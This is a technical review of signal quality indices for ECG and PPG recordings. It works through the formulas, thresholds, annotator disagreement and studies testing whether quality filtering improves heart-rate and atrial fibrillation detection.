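baseline index = 1 − (power from 0 to 1 Hz / power from 0 to 40 Hz)

One grading scheme for the baseline drift index rates 0.95 or more as optimal, 0.90 to 0.95 as suspicious and anything lower as unqualified. Extra noise can improve this score. If the ECG has a power of 4 units and the drift 1 unit, the index is 4/5, or 0.80, and the window is unqualified. Adding 15 units of muscle noise below 40 Hz raises the index to 19/20, or 0.95, which is rated optimal. A high-pass filter also brings the index close to 1, even if it has distorted the ST segment.

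Elgendi computed a signal quality index for the photoplethysmogram (PPG) by dividing the power from 1 to 2.25 Hz by the power from 0 to 8 Hz. Footsteps at 110 a minute, or 1.8 Hz, fall within the narrower band, so the index does not distinguish them from a pulse.

### Agreement between two beat detectors

Two beat detectors that work differently tend to make different mistakes in noise. If they mark the same beats, the beats are probably real. Li, Mark and Clifford combined a detector that filters and integrates the trace with one that measures the length of the curve, which increases wherever the trace is steep. Both find more than 99.6% of beats in a standard arrhythmia database, but the length-based detector marks many more false beats when the signal is noisy. The index is:

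beat agreement = matched beats / all beats found by either detector

Two marks match if they lie within 150 milliseconds of each other, and each matched pair counts as one beat.

Suppose a 10-second window contains 12 real beats. The filter-based detector finds all 12. The length-based detector finds 11 of them and also marks three artifacts, for a total of 14. The detectors match on 11 beats and together mark 12 + 14 − 11 = 15 different points, so the agreement is 11/15, or 0.73.

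Other researchers changed the denominator. One variant comes from Clifford, Lopez and colleagues, in *Signal Quality Indices and Data Fusion for Determining Acceptability of Electrocardiograms* (2011), who counted only the beats found by the length-based detector. The same window then receives three different scores:

| Formula | Score |
|---|---|
| Li, Mark and Clifford: matched / all distinct beats | 11/15 = 0.73 |
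| Clifford and colleagues: matched / beats from the length-based detector | 11/14 = 0.79 |
| Zhao and Zhang: 2 × matched / sum of both counts | 22/26 = 0.85 |

A threshold of 0.8 would reject this window under two of the formulas and accept it under the third. The abbreviation "sSQI" is also ambiguous, since it means the QRS-band share in the 2007 paper and skewness in the 2011 paper.

Beat agreement is misleadingly high when both detectors make the same mistake. If both find the 12 real beats and mark the same five artifacts as beats, the agreement is a perfect 17/17, but the heart rate comes out as 102 beats per minute instead of 72. Agreement can also be too low for a clean ECG. If the length-based detector marks every tall T wave as an extra beat, agreement drops to 12/24, or 0.5, even though the other detector is correct.

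To address the T-wave problem, Li, Mark and Clifford added a second measure, which compares the filter-based detector's results across several leads, because a T wave that is tall in one lead may be small in another. This measure needs at least two leads, so it does not work with a single-lead patch.

### Plausible intervals and a typical beat

Another family of indices checks whether the detected beats could have come from a heart, and whether they resemble one another. *PulseDB*, which describes a large collection of ECG and PPG recordings, applies three limits to each 10-second segment:

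1. The heart rate is between 40 and 180 beats per minute.
2. No gap between successive peaks exceeds 3 seconds.
3. The longest interval is less than 2.2 times the shortest.

If the segment passes, the software cuts out a window around each peak, as wide as the median interval between peaks, and averages these windows into a template. The index is the mean correlation between the individual beats and the template, where 1 means that every beat has the same shape as the template.

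The limits can reject a segment with a false beat but accept one with a missed beat. In a steady rhythm with intervals of 800 milliseconds, a false beat 300 milliseconds after a real one makes the longest interval 2.7 times the shortest, so the segment fails. A missed beat creates an interval of 1,600 milliseconds, which is only twice the shortest, so the segment passes.

*High-Reliability Signal Quality Validation for Biosignals Using Sensor Fusion and Software Indices* justifies such limits on the grounds that the RR interval changes smoothly in stable conditions, so an abrupt jump often comes from an artifact or a detection error. The RR interval does not change smoothly in atrial fibrillation (AF), so these limits can reject even a clear AF recording.

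A regular artifact can pass every check. Footsteps at 110 a minute give a PPG a plausible heart rate, regular intervals and similarly shaped peaks, so the signal can correlate strongly with the template even if the pulse isn't visible.

### Combining indices and setting a threshold

Because each index misses different faults, most systems use several. Li, Mark and Clifford start from beat agreement and adjust it:

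| Kurtosis | QRS-band share | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | Agreement between detectors or between leads, whichever is higher |
| Pass | Fail | Agreement between detectors |
| Fail | Pass | 0.7 × the higher of the two |
| Fail | Fail | 0.7 × agreement between detectors |

The score leaves out agreement between leads when the QRS-band share fails its test, because one artifact can appear on two leads and produce matching false beats. In the example with a beat agreement of 0.73, failing both tests would multiply that value by 0.7, lowering the score to 0.51. Its developers call the factor of 0.7 fairly arbitrary and expect users to tune the score to each application.

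Zhao and Zhang let the indices vote. With four indices, an ECG is excellent if at least three are optimal and none is unqualified. They tested the indices separately and together on 300 ECGs from a 2011 competition, half of them acceptable:

| Index | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Beat agreement | 86.3% |
| Relative baseline power | 83.0% |
| Kurtosis | 82.3% |
| QRS-band share | 77.0% |
| Variability of the RR interval | 74.3% |
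| First four combined | 91.3% |
| All five combined | 89.7% |

Combining four indices clearly improved the result, but adding RR variability made it slightly worse. The labels were poorly suited to this test because volunteers had graded all twelve leads together, while the indices used only lead II. An ECG with a clean lead II and a missing chest lead could therefore be labelled unacceptable, and an index that passed it would be marked wrong.

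A trained classifier can replace the hand-written rules. Clifford and colleagues computed six indices on each of twelve leads and gave the resulting 72 numbers to several classifiers. One of the two best was a support vector machine, which treats each ECG as a point in a 72-dimensional space and looks for the boundary that best separates acceptable from unacceptable examples. It can learn combinations that people would be unlikely to write as rules, such as how noise on one lead relates to noise on another, but it can also learn mistakes in the labels.

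A threshold turns any quality score into a decision to accept or reject the signal. *Activity Type Effects Signal Quality in Electrocardiogram Devices* describes a typical rule for a 10-second window that moves forward one second at a time. The software rejects the window if beat agreement is below 0.7, if the mean heart rate is below 30 or above 240 beats per minute, or if the rate differs by more than 10 beats per minute from that of the previous window. In the example above, 11 matched beats out of 15 would pass, but one more false beat would lower the agreement to 11/16, or 0.69, and the window would fail.

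Le and colleagues' software lets users chain such rules and set each threshold. The researchers recommend using at least two statistical indices and at least two based on the shape of the beat, because statistical indices suit longer segments and shape-based indices suit shorter ones.

A stricter threshold rejects more artifacts but also more usable signal. Clifford and colleagues argued that accepting a noisy ECG is usually worse than rejecting a good one, because the person making the recording can repeat it. That applies to a ten-second ECG in a clinic, but not to a Holter recording from the previous day, where a rejected minute can't be recorded again.

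### Networks that score the waveform directly

A neural network can learn to judge quality without any of these formulas. *Deep Learning Signal Quality Assessment for Continuous Wearable ECG Monitoring* (Ribeiro, Almeida and colleagues, 2025) describes software that filters a single-lead ECG to 1–40 Hz, cuts it into 10-second windows and normalises each one. Convolutional layers then reduce each window to a single score, and a threshold on that score separates artifact from usable signal.

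The team built this network from one that already detected AF and had been trained on more than 88,000 ECGs. They continued its training on windows that a cardiologist had labelled as artifact or not, aiming to preserve what it had learned about heartbeats. Other teams train on quality labels alone from the start or first convert the trace into an image.

Networks can use shape, timing and frequency together, so they avoid some of the errors of single indices, but it is harder to see why they rejected a window. Mao, Weisbjerg and Puthusserypady (2026) addressed part of this problem in *Wearable ECG Quality Assessment* by comparing their network's output with data on the wearer's physical activity, which can help explain where the noise came from.

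Training a network also requires many hours of labelled signal, and hand-labelling is slow. *QualityFM* (2025), which presents a large network for intensive care signals, instead grades segments with a combination of formulas. Its PPG score includes skewness, entropy and the perfusion index, and its ECG score includes the share of detected beats that seem reliable. This allows the use of far more data, but a network trained on these grades can also learn the formulas' mistakes.

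### The 2011 challenge

For years, the standard test of ECG quality software came from a competition, the PhysioNet/Computing in Cardiology Challenge 2011. Its goal was a phone program that health workers in remote areas could use to decide, while the patient was still present, whether to record the ECG again. The winning methods are now out of date, but researchers have continued to use the recordings and labels.

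*Improving the Quality of ECGs Collected Using Mobile Phones* (Silva, Moody and Celi, 2011) describes 2,000 ten-second, twelve-lead ECGs. Twenty-three volunteers, ten of whom had never read an ECG before, graded them from A to F. The organisers converted the grades to numbers (A = 0.95, B = 0.85, C = 0.75, D = 0.6, F = 0) and averaged them for each ECG. An ECG counted as acceptable if it had at least two grades, an average of at least 0.7 and no more than one F.

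Under this rule, one F outweighed three Bs, because the four grades averaged only 0.64. A missing lead meant a D at best, even if the other eleven leads were perfect. Volunteers' grades on a second viewing matched their first 95% of the time, and volunteers with no experience agreed with the final labels in 93% of cases.

The best program classified 93.2% of the test ECGs correctly, in an event where teams could inspect the 500 ECGs and had five attempts at classifying them. The best score was 91.4% when the programs had to run on a phone, and 0.873 in a final event that used unseen ECGs and penalised slow programs. About 70% of the ECGs were acceptable, so a program that accepted all of them would have scored about 70%.

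Clifford and colleagues showed how much a score can depend on the definition of quality. They labelled the ECGs themselves and scored 92.6% before the deadline. They later decided that their labels had been too strict and relaxed them to accept noisier leads. Their score rose to 94.0%, higher than the winner's. But the same classifier reached only 88% against their revised labels on ECGs it had not seen in training.

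### Accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Recent studies use long recordings from wearable devices, which are closer to what a quality filter has to handle.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested their network on 165,168 ten-second windows from 173 people who had worn a patch for a day or a week. With different patients in the training and test sets, sensitivity was 0.896 and specificity was 0.978. The published F1 score of 0.911 is consistent with these figures only if artifact is the positive class, so the network detected about 90% of artifacts and wrongly rejected about 2% of usable windows.

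The proportion of artifacts among the windows the network keeps depends on how common artifacts were to begin with. In this study, 24% of windows were artifacts. At that rate, the network would keep about 770 of every 1,000 windows, and 25 of those (3%) would be artifacts. If half the windows were artifacts, as they might be during exercise, almost 10% of the windows it kept would be artifacts.

The network did worse when the team trained it on one group of patients and tested it on the other. It caught 77% of artifacts when trained on the week-long recordings and tested on the day-long ones, and 87% in the opposite direction. Both groups wore the same type of sensor in the same position, so a change of device cannot explain the drop. One possible reason is that the cardiologist applied the "artifact" label differently in the two groups, because day-long windows could also be labelled "other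 abnormalities", a category missing from the week-long recordings.

In *Deep learning method for ECG signal quality assessment* (2026), Fleury, Dubois and colleagues introduced a database of 319 Holter recordings with three grades of quality. They trained a network on 200 of the recordings and tested it on 1,850 five-second segments from the rest.

| Grade | Meaning | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Little or no noise | 91.4% |
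| N1 | Noisy, but QRS complexes still identifiable | 79.4% |
| N2 | Too noisy to interpret | 55.7% |

The low score for N2 matters because a filter for a heart-rate monitor should keep N1, which is good enough for measuring heart rate, and discard N2, which is not. This network is least reliable at distinguishing between the two.

It did better at separating clean segments from all others, with an accuracy of 90.0%, and it recognised 98.2% of clean segments. But the published scores imply that it detected only about 80% of the noisy segments, and that about 15% of the segments it labelled clean were noisy. The team deliberately included many difficult cases, such as severe noise together with extra beats, so these figures should be better on an ordinary Holter recording.

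The least favourable result for neural networks comes from Tabassum, Mummidi and colleagues, in *Evaluating ECG Signal Quality Assessment Methods on Real-World Wearable Data* (2026). They compared four publicly available methods: template matching, fuzzy logic, a set of rules, and a neural network with convolutional and recurrent layers. They tested these on 460 segments of clean ECG with added noise and on 3,403 segments, graded by two clinicians, from a patch that patients wore for 14 days.

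| | Network | Rule-based method |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with added noise | 88.5% | Lower than the network's |
| Accuracy on patch data, equal numbers of each class | 75.0% | About 72% |
| Time per segment | 5,509 ms | 5.9 ms |
| Segments per second | 0.18 | 170.4 |

The network was the best of the four in both tests, but on real data, where guessing would have scored 50%, it beat the rules by only 4% in relative terms. The rules processed about 950 times as many segments per second. If each segment lasted 10 seconds, a 14-day recording would take the network more than a week and the rules about 12 minutes. A faster computer or a smaller network would narrow this gap, so it reflects this network more than neural networks in general.

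These accuracies are not directly comparable because the share of good signal differs between datasets. *Lightweight ResNet-Based Deep Learning for Photoplethysmography Signal Quality Assessment* (2025) uses two PPG test sets. Experts labelled 52.1% of one and 72.1% of the other as good, so a program that labelled everything as good would be 20 percentage points more accurate on the second set.

### Why scores fall on real recordings

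Part of the gap comes from the test noise. The benchmark of Tabassum and colleagues contained baseline wander, muscle noise and electrode motion artifact at six set levels. The network had 94.2% accuracy and 91.5% recall with muscle noise, but only 80.8% accuracy and 66.2% recall with electrode motion. On a patch worn for two weeks, different artifacts overlap, start and stop within a segment, and include loss of contact. Added noise cannot reproduce these conditions, so tuning on synthetic noise exposes a method to few such cases.

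Overlap between training and test data can also inflate a laboratory score. *Deep Learning-based Signal Quality Assessment in Wearable ECG Monitoring* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reported 99.7% accuracy in separating usable from unusable ECG. The study used only 18 long recordings, cut into 10-second windows that overlapped by half, and the paper describes no step to keep all of a patient's windows in the same set. Accuracy stayed between 99.64% and 99.74% in all five rounds of testing, which would be surprising if each round had involved different patients. So the network had probably trained on parts of the windows it was tested on.

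#### Disagreement among annotators

No physical measurement settles whether a segment is usable, so the reference is a person's opinion. Researchers usually measure agreement between two people with Cohen's kappa (κ), which corrects for lucky matches:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

In the PPG study by Elgendi, two annotators agreed on 66% of the recordings, when 35% would be expected by chance. Kappa was therefore (0.66 − 0.35) / (1 − 0.35), or 0.48, which is only moderate. *Impact of Label Noise on the Learning Based Models* (Ding, Pereira and colleagues, 2022) and other studies report much closer agreement.

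| Study | Choices | κ |
|---|---|---|
| Elgendi | PPG: excellent, acceptable, unfit | 0.48 |
| Ding and colleagues | PPG: good, bad, not sure | 0.87 |
| Tabassum and colleagues | ECG: scale of interpretability | 0.88 |
| Nakano and colleagues, same annotator again | ECG: AF, non-AF, noise | 0.91 |
| Nakano and colleagues, second cardiologist | ECG: AF, non-AF, noise | 0.95 |

People seem to agree on whether a signal is broadly readable, but they agree less on how good it is. Fleury and colleagues' network also had the most trouble with the finer distinction.

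However, disagreement between clinicians cannot explain the 75.0% score on patch data. With two equally common classes, a kappa of 0.88 corresponds to 94% agreement, so a method that judged as well as a second clinician would have scored far higher.

#### Mislabelled training data

Annotators also make mistakes. The doctors who labelled PPG segments for Le and colleagues went through them twice and reversed just under 10% of their first decisions. Most of the reversals were on segments they had labelled early, when they were still unfamiliar with the data. Many projects have no second round of labelling. Ding and colleagues had five annotators label the same 100 segments to check their agreement, then divided the rest of the 78,278 segments among them, so nobody checked those labels.

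To measure the effect of labelling errors, researchers reversed 10% to 50% of the labels in their training data. The accuracy of a support vector machine fell by as much as 30%, while two neural networks lost less. The 10% case is more relevant than the 50% case, which is unrealistic because labels reversed at random half the time contain no information. A network trained on the original labels gave a score near zero to almost any segment that contained an artifact. With 10% of the labels reversed, its scores became much less certain, and even segments without artifacts received a wide range of scores. As a result, no single threshold could separate good segments from bad ones as cleanly.

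For the same number of mistakes, labelling bad segments as good did more harm than labelling good ones as bad. Ding and colleagues suggest that labelling bad segments as good blurs their strict definition of a good segment. An annotator who labels doubtful recordings as good may therefore damage a quality filter more than one who is too strict.

#### Different definitions of "usable"

Even perfect labels reflect only the criterion the annotators were given. Elgendi objected to labelling a PPG as good whenever the heart rate is readable, because such labels don't show whether the pulse shape is preserved. Ma and colleagues used an ECG database with a similar distinction. In class A all the waves are clearly visible, in class B only the QRS complexes are, and class C signals are unusable.

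| Purpose | Accepted classes | Share of windows accepted | Accuracy of the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening for arrhythmias | A and B | 84% | 99.7% |
| Diagnosis | A | 52% | 96.4% |

The same recordings thus lose 16% of their windows under one definition and 48% under the other. A filter trained for diagnosis would score badly against screening labels, even if it did exactly what it was trained to do. Haidamous and Hoog Antink avoid human definitions by basing quality on the errors of the algorithm that will use the signal.

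A long segment can contain some noise and still be readable. Nakano and colleagues reviewed 50 thirty-second ECGs that contained some noise, and 37 were readable. A filter that rejects every segment containing noise would discard those 37, while one that rejects only segments with an unreadable rhythm would keep them.

Syversen, Zhang and Batty (2024), in *Assessment of ECG Signal Quality Index Algorithms Using Synthetic ECG Data*, tested how well four public indices agree with a cardiologist when the user expects more from an index than it can measure. They used four kinds of disturbance to generate 16 artificial ECGs at the points where the indices switch from accepting to rejecting. When asked whether each ECG gave a plausible heart rate, the cardiologist agreed with the index's decision in 9 to 15 cases, depending on the index. When the question was whether the ECG was clinically useful,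 agreement fell to 4 to 10 cases.

Sixteen borderline signals and one cardiologist are too few to rank the indices, and agreement should be better on signals that are clearly good or clearly bad. But the cardiologist saw the same 16 ECGs both times, so the drop came entirely from changing the question.

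## Whether quality filtering improves heart-rate and rhythm results

A quality index can agree with cardiologists on nearly every segment and still barely improve the results of the model that receives the filtered signal. The model may already be accurate despite the noise, or its errors may have causes other than noise. Researchers have to compare the model's results with and without the filter to find out whether it helps, and many never make this comparison.

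### What a fair test needs

A fair test of a quality filter runs the same model on the same recordings with and without the filter. If the model changes too, nobody can tell which change affected the results. Researchers also have to report coverage, the share of segments the filter keeps, because almost any model can look good on only the easiest few segments. They have to count the rejected segments as well, including how many contained the condition and how many the model would have classified correctly.

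Suppose a model analyses 1,000 windows, of which 200 are noisy. It is right on 95% of the clean windows (760 of 800) and 60% of the noisy ones (120 of 200). The table compares three ways of withholding 200 windows. One is an imperfect filter, which rejects 160 noisy windows and 40 clean ones.

| | No filter | Perfect filter | Imperfect filter | 200 windows dropped at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
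| Correct decisions | 880 | 760 | 746 | 704 |
| Wrong decisions | 120 | 40 | 54 | 96 |
| Accuracy on the windows kept | 88% | 95% | 93% | 88% |

The perfect filter raises accuracy from 88% to 95%, but the number of correct decisions falls from 880 to 760. It prevents 80 errors and gives up 120 correct decisions, or 1.5 for each error. Filtering is worthwhile if a wrong decision does more than 1.5 times as much harm as a correct one does good. The case for it weakens as models get better at handling noise. If the model were right on 90% of the noisy windows, the filter would give up nine correct decisions for each error it prevented.

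Dropping a fifth of windows at random removes about a fifth of the errors without improving accuracy, so a fall in false positives alone is weak evidence that quality filtering helps. Sološenko and colleagues, for example, reduced false positives by withholding their interval-based detector's uncertain decisions, but part of the drop came from issuing fewer decisions. With the longest artifacts, about 30% of all decisions were uncertain, and withholding that many at random would have removed about 30% of the false positives.

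### A direct test in screening for atrial fibrillation

In 2015, Julien Oster and Gari Clifford studied how noise affects AF detection from RR intervals. According to Halvaei and colleagues, they judged signal quality by comparing two beat detectors. They added noise to long-term ECGs and reported how well AF was detected at each signal-to-noise ratio. A 2019 study of intensive care recordings reported 94% fewer false AF detections after a step that identified artifacts. Neither study considered the noise people produce when recording their own ECGs at home.

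In 2021, Halvaei and colleagues tested a filter on recordings from the StrokeStop screening study, whose participants were 75 or 76 years old and recorded themselves an average of 26 times over two weeks. Experts had reviewed 81,063 of the recordings, and 259 of those showed atrial fibrillation.

The team tested the filter only on the 5,586 of these recordings that commercial software had flagged as irregular and that an expert would therefore have to check. These included 237 of the 259 AF recordings, so the test's sensitivity figures don't cover the other 22.

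The filter checks single beats instead of whole segments. After a peak detector marks a beat, a small convolutional network examines the 400 milliseconds around the mark and classifies it as a heartbeat or noise. In a separate test, the network caught 96.4% of the false beats and accepted 96.9% of the real ones. The AF detector then skips any group of RR intervals that contains a false beat, unless the real beats around it are normally spaced, in which case the software deletes the false beat and keeps the group. A short burst of noise therefore removes only a few intervals, whereas a segment-based filter might discard the whole recording.

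The team randomly split the participants into a tuning half and a test half ten times. It tuned the AF detector separately with and without the filter, minimizing false positives while keeping sensitivity at 99% or higher.

| | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| False positive rate | 87.5% | 65.0% |
| Precision | 4.6% | 6.2% |
| Recordings to review for each AF recording found | 22 | 16 |

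In one of the ten divisions, the number of recordings an expert would have to review fell from 2,511 to 1,913. The paper describes the improvement as a 22.5% reduction, but this is the difference in percentage points. The filter removed about 26% of the false positives. The detector missed no patient with AF, because patients had several recordings and one detection was enough.

This test meets most of the requirements for a fair comparison. The published counts imply that every recording stayed in the calculation, so a recording that lost most of its beats to the filter still counted as correct or incorrect. However, the paper does not report how many intervals the filter removed. The tuning also shortened the detector's window from eight RR intervals to four, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the filter alone.

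Precision stayed low because AF was rare and noise was only one cause of the false positives. An expert who reviewed every flagged recording would find AF in 4.2% of them, so the unfiltered detector, with a precision of 4.6%, was hardly better than no detector. In about half of the flagged recordings, the network classified fewer than 5% of the detected beats as false. Much of the irregularity in those recordings was probably real, caused by extra beats or short runs of fast rhythm, so a noise filter cannot remove it.

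The benefit was smaller on a second collection, from a 2017 competition. Filtering reduced the false positive rate from 83.0% to 70.1%, but also lowered sensitivity from 98.7% to 98.0%. The AF detector was simple, even for 2021, and used only RR intervals, so the result is weak evidence of how filtering would affect a network that uses the waveform.

### Heart rate from a wristband in hospital

Zhao, Lahdenoja and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the impact of signal quality on heart rate detection*, made simultaneous wristband PPG and ECG recordings of 49 heart patients in a Finnish hospital, for up to about 24 hours. They labelled all the PPG by hand as good or bad. The test data came from 24 patients, six of whom had AF. They labelled 41.5% of the test PPG as bad, with a higher share in AF (50%) than in normal rhythm (40%).

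The team filtered the data in two ways. A quality classifier labeled each one-minute segment good or bad using five features, such as how closely the pulses matched a template. After a peak detector had found the pulses, an interval filter discarded those where the time between pulses changed too erratically, as measured by the standard deviation of the differences between successive intervals. The table shows the average error in beats per minute compared with the ECG.

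| Filtering | Normal rhythm | AF |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.55 | 23.87 |
| Quality classifier only | 8.26 | 17.46 |
| Interval filter only | 7.32 | 12.01 |
| Both | 6.85 | 11.09 |
| Manual quality labels only | 8.01 | 18.08 |

The quality classifier alone reduced the heart-rate error by 34% in normal rhythm and 27% in AF. The interval filter alone reduced it by 42% and 50%. Adding the classifier to the interval filter reduced the error by only another 0.5 beats per minute in normal rhythm and 0.9 in AF. The paper's abstract cites a 47% reduction across both groups as support for quality assessment, but that figure comes from the interval filter without the classifier.

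The errors were almost the same when the team replaced the classifier's output with the manual labels, so a more accurate classifier would hardly have helped. Based on the share of bad signal, the estimated average error on the rejected data was about 19 beats per minute in normal rhythm and 30 in AF, so the labels did pick out the worse data. But in AF, even the signal that people considered good gave an average error of 18 beats per minute, far too much for clinical use.

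The interval filter's success in AF needs caution, because irregular intervals are also the main sign of AF. In this example, a false beat in a steady rhythm and a short stretch of real AF give similar values:

| | Intervals (ms) | Successive differences (ms) | Standard deviation of the differences (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady rhythm with one false beat | 800, 300, 500, 800 | −500, 200, 300 | 356 |
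| AF | 600, 1100, 700, 1000 | 500, −400, 300 | 386 |

A threshold that rejects false beats also rejects genuine atrial fibrillation (AF). The actual filter smoothed the data first, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Zhao and colleagues report that far fewer AF measurements remained after both filters. Some of the improvement in AF results may therefore come from discarding the most irregular stretches of AF.

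Under the guidelines the team followed, a heart rate is acceptable if it is within 10% or 5 beats per minute of the true value. With both filters at stricter settings, the average error fell below 5 beats per minute, but only 35% to 45% of the signal remained. The interval filter alone kept less than 25% at the same accuracy. The classifier is therefore more useful than it appears in the first table, because it lets a monitor keep more data at a given accuracy. Even so, losing more than half the recording is a serious drawback, and an average error below 5 beats per minute still allows many single readings to be much further off.

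The benefit also depended on how the software calculated heart rate. An alternative method, autocorrelation, finds the delay at which the signal best matches a shifted copy of itself. Because it relies on repetition, it is unsuited to irregular rhythms such as AF, even when the signal is clean. The quality classifier reduced this method's error by 30% in normal rhythm but by only 8% in AF, from 29.62 to 27.16 beats per minute.

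Filtering helped less on 14 recordings from an American intensive care unit. The average error was 4.17 beats per minute without any filter, 3.75 with the classifier alone and 3.45 with both filters. Patients there probably moved less, and annotators judged 28% of the signal bad.

This is the clearest of the heart-rate tests because it reports each filter's error separately and shows how that error changes with coverage. Its confidence intervals look narrow because the researchers had thousands of segments, but all the AF segments came from six patients. The researchers also mention that a few very large errors, possibly caused by poorly placed ECG electrodes, affected the averages. In those cases the reference may have been wrong, which a PPG filter cannot correct.

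### Two neural networks with and without a filter

*BayesBeat* (2020) gives the most detailed comparison for neural networks, testing two ways of rejecting windows on wrist PPG. Its networks are now out of date, but few later papers report the same figures before and after filtering.

DeepBeat, a network from another team, predicts both whether each window shows AF and whether its quality is poor, good or excellent. The quality rating can serve as a filter. BayesBeat doesn't rate quality, but it can withhold decisions that it estimates are uncertain. It estimates uncertainty by learning a range of values for each weight instead of a single number.

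The BayesBeat team retrained DeepBeat and tested both networks on 24,579 windows of 25 seconds from 23 people not included in training. AF was present in 39% of the windows. The last column below gives an estimate, based on the published scores, of how many of all the AF windows the network still reported, counting rejected windows as missed.

| Network | Windows accepted | Coverage | Sensitivity | Specificity | F1 | Share of all AF windows found |
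|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepBeat | All | 100% | 0.803 | 0.568 | 0.652 | 80% |
| DeepBeat | Good or excellent | 28% | 0.721 | 0.830 | 0.646 | 13% |
| DeepBeat | Excellent | 19% | 0.688 | 0.845 | 0.580 | 6% |
| BayesBeat | All | 100% | 0.722 | 0.720 | 0.671 | 72% |
| BayesBeat | Low uncertainty | 54% | 0.728 | 0.892 | 0.754 | 35% |

Rejecting poor windows made DeepBeat better at recognising the absence of AF but did not improve its F1 score, partly because a smaller share of the accepted windows had AF, which lowered precision. The scores imply that this share was only about 25%. At the original share, the same sensitivity and specificity would have given an F1 of about 0.73.

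The filter removed about 86% of DeepBeat's false AF reports, but also about 84% of the true ones, so withholding AF reports at random would have worked almost as well. BayesBeat's uncertainty limit was more selective, removing about 78% of BayesBeat's false AF reports and 52% of the true ones.

On 125,629 windows from 35 intensive care patients, DeepBeat's quality filter worsened detection of atrial fibrillation (AF) even among the windows it kept. It kept 61% of them, and on those, sensitivity fell from 0.692 to 0.540 and the AUC from 0.810 to 0.785. The filter may have rejected the irregular pulses of obvious AF as noise, leaving the harder cases. BayesBeat's uncertainty limit kept 85% of windows and raised F1 from 0.822 to 0.867, but the share of all AF windows found dropped from 79% to about 66%.

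These results favour rejecting windows by the model's own uncertainty over rejecting them by apparent quality. But the BayesBeat team never applied DeepBeat's quality grades to BayesBeat, or an uncertainty limit to DeepBeat, so the networks themselves may explain the difference. DeepBeat's grades were also unreliable. People had labelled only a small part of the data, and a model had labelled the rest. The BayesBeat team shows noisy windows labelled "excellent" and clear ones labelled "poor". A filter with better labels might have performed better.

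### Newer networks without a filter

Since then, networks that analyse every window have outperformed older ones that reject some. He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *CAP*, trained a network on five-minute PPG recordings from an emergency department together with summaries of the patients' medical records. They then adapted it to detect AF and compared it with earlier networks on the Stanford collection that the BayesBeat team had used.

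| Network | Year | Coverage | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepBeat | 2020 | 28% | 0.646 |
| BayesBeat | 2020 | 54% | 0.754 |
| SiamQuality | 2024 | 100% | 0.770 |
| GPT-PPG, largest version | 2025 | 100% | 0.841 |
| CAP | 2026 | 100% | 0.883 |

The comparison is approximate, partly because the scores may come from different test sets. The scores for the two oldest networks are identical to those the BayesBeat team obtained on its own 24,579 test windows, whereas He and colleagues elsewhere sort 38,147 AF test windows by quality. BayesBeat's filtered score also has a wide 99% confidence interval, at plus or minus 0.234. Still, the gap between 0.883 on all the data and 0.754 on half of it suggests that a better network can improve results more than filtering does.

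CAP seems to adjust to poor signal quality instead of rejecting low-quality windows. It combines features from its preliminary training on long recordings with features describing the local shape of the pulse. The features from preliminary training received an average weight of 0.43 in windows with a quality score above 90%, and 0.61 in windows below 50%, which were about a tenth of the total. A network that depends less on pulse shape when the shape is unreliable might extract useful information from noisy windows that a filter would discard.

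He and colleagues do not report CAP's accuracy in each quality group, so it is unclear whether the adjustment worked. They also did not test CAP with a quality filter, which might improve its results by a few more points or might discard windows that CAP already gets right. The team did use a quality filter earlier, to choose the recordings for preliminary training.

### Accuracy grouped by quality

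Some researchers run a model once and compare its accuracy on good and bad recordings. Han, Heo and colleagues (2025) did this with a new quality score in *Diffusion-Based Electrocardiography Noise Quantification via Anomaly Detection*. They turned ECGs into images of frequency over time and trained a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise step by step, on clean examples only. To score a recording, the software adds noise to its image, has the network restore it, and gives a higher score the more closely the result matches the original image. Because the network has learned only what clean ECGs look like, it reproduces clean images almost exactly but not noisy ones.

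The team then trained a separate classifier to distinguish AF from normal rhythm, using 1,780 ECGs with AF and 8,125 without. It was less accurate on recordings with lower quality scores. Han and colleagues conclude that clinicians could use the score to filter out unreliable segments and improve diagnosis.

This evidence is weaker than a before-and-after test because the groups with low scores could contain more AF. In another part of the study, clean ECGs with abnormalities scored lower than clean normal ones. Suppose a classifier recognises 98% of normal ECGs and 85% of AF, and noise has no effect on it at all:

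| | Share with AF | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| High quality score | 10% | 96.7% |
| Low quality score | 50% | 91.5% |

In this example, accuracy falls by 5 points as the quality score falls, although noise plays no role. A filter would raise average accuracy simply by discarding patients with AF. To separate the effect of noise from that of rhythm, the researchers could have compared accuracy across quality levels within each rhythm, or added noise to the same recordings.

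Grouping results by quality score also does not show what share of recordings a filter would keep. If only 2% of recordings have very low scores, removing them can barely change the overall result, however badly the classifier does on them. The study does not choose a quality threshold for AF detection or report how many recordings one would reject.

The score can also understate short bursts of noise because it averages over 10 seconds, as Han and colleagues point out. One segment scored 26.4 overall but 22.1 in the noisy part. Short bursts were the main source of false beats in the StrokeStop recordings, so a filter based on this score might let through the noise that most harms a rhythm detector.

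The score is more convincing when the signal is lost completely. In one overnight sleep recording, it dropped after 8.6 hours and stayed low, and the researchers confirmed by eye that the heartbeat was no longer visible. No rhythm model could use that part of the recording, so discarding it loses no usable rhythm data.

### Filters without a test of the results

Many papers on quality indices stop before testing whether filtering improves heart-rate or rhythm results, which is what matters to a patient. In *Self-Supervised and Topological Signal-Quality Assessment for Any PPG Device*, Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present an index that needs no human labels. They trained a network on 276 hours of wrist PPG from two devices to produce similar summaries for two altered copies of the same 8-second window. Further software reduces each summary to four numbers, groups similar windows and accepts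 the largest group as clean.

The filter removes roughly 24% of the windows. Shao and colleagues did not measure whether the remaining windows give more accurate heart rates or rhythm labels, and leave this to future work. They cite earlier studies in which discarding poor segments reduced errors, but those studies used different indices, which would have discarded different segments.

Instead, they checked how well the groups separated and how often their index agreed with two existing methods that compare each pulse with a template. When all three methods accepted the same share of windows, the index agreed with one method on 82% of windows and with the other on 87%. Agreement expected by chance was 64%, so Cohen's kappa is about 0.51 and 0.66. The methods disagree about many windows, and only a test of the final results could show which is right.

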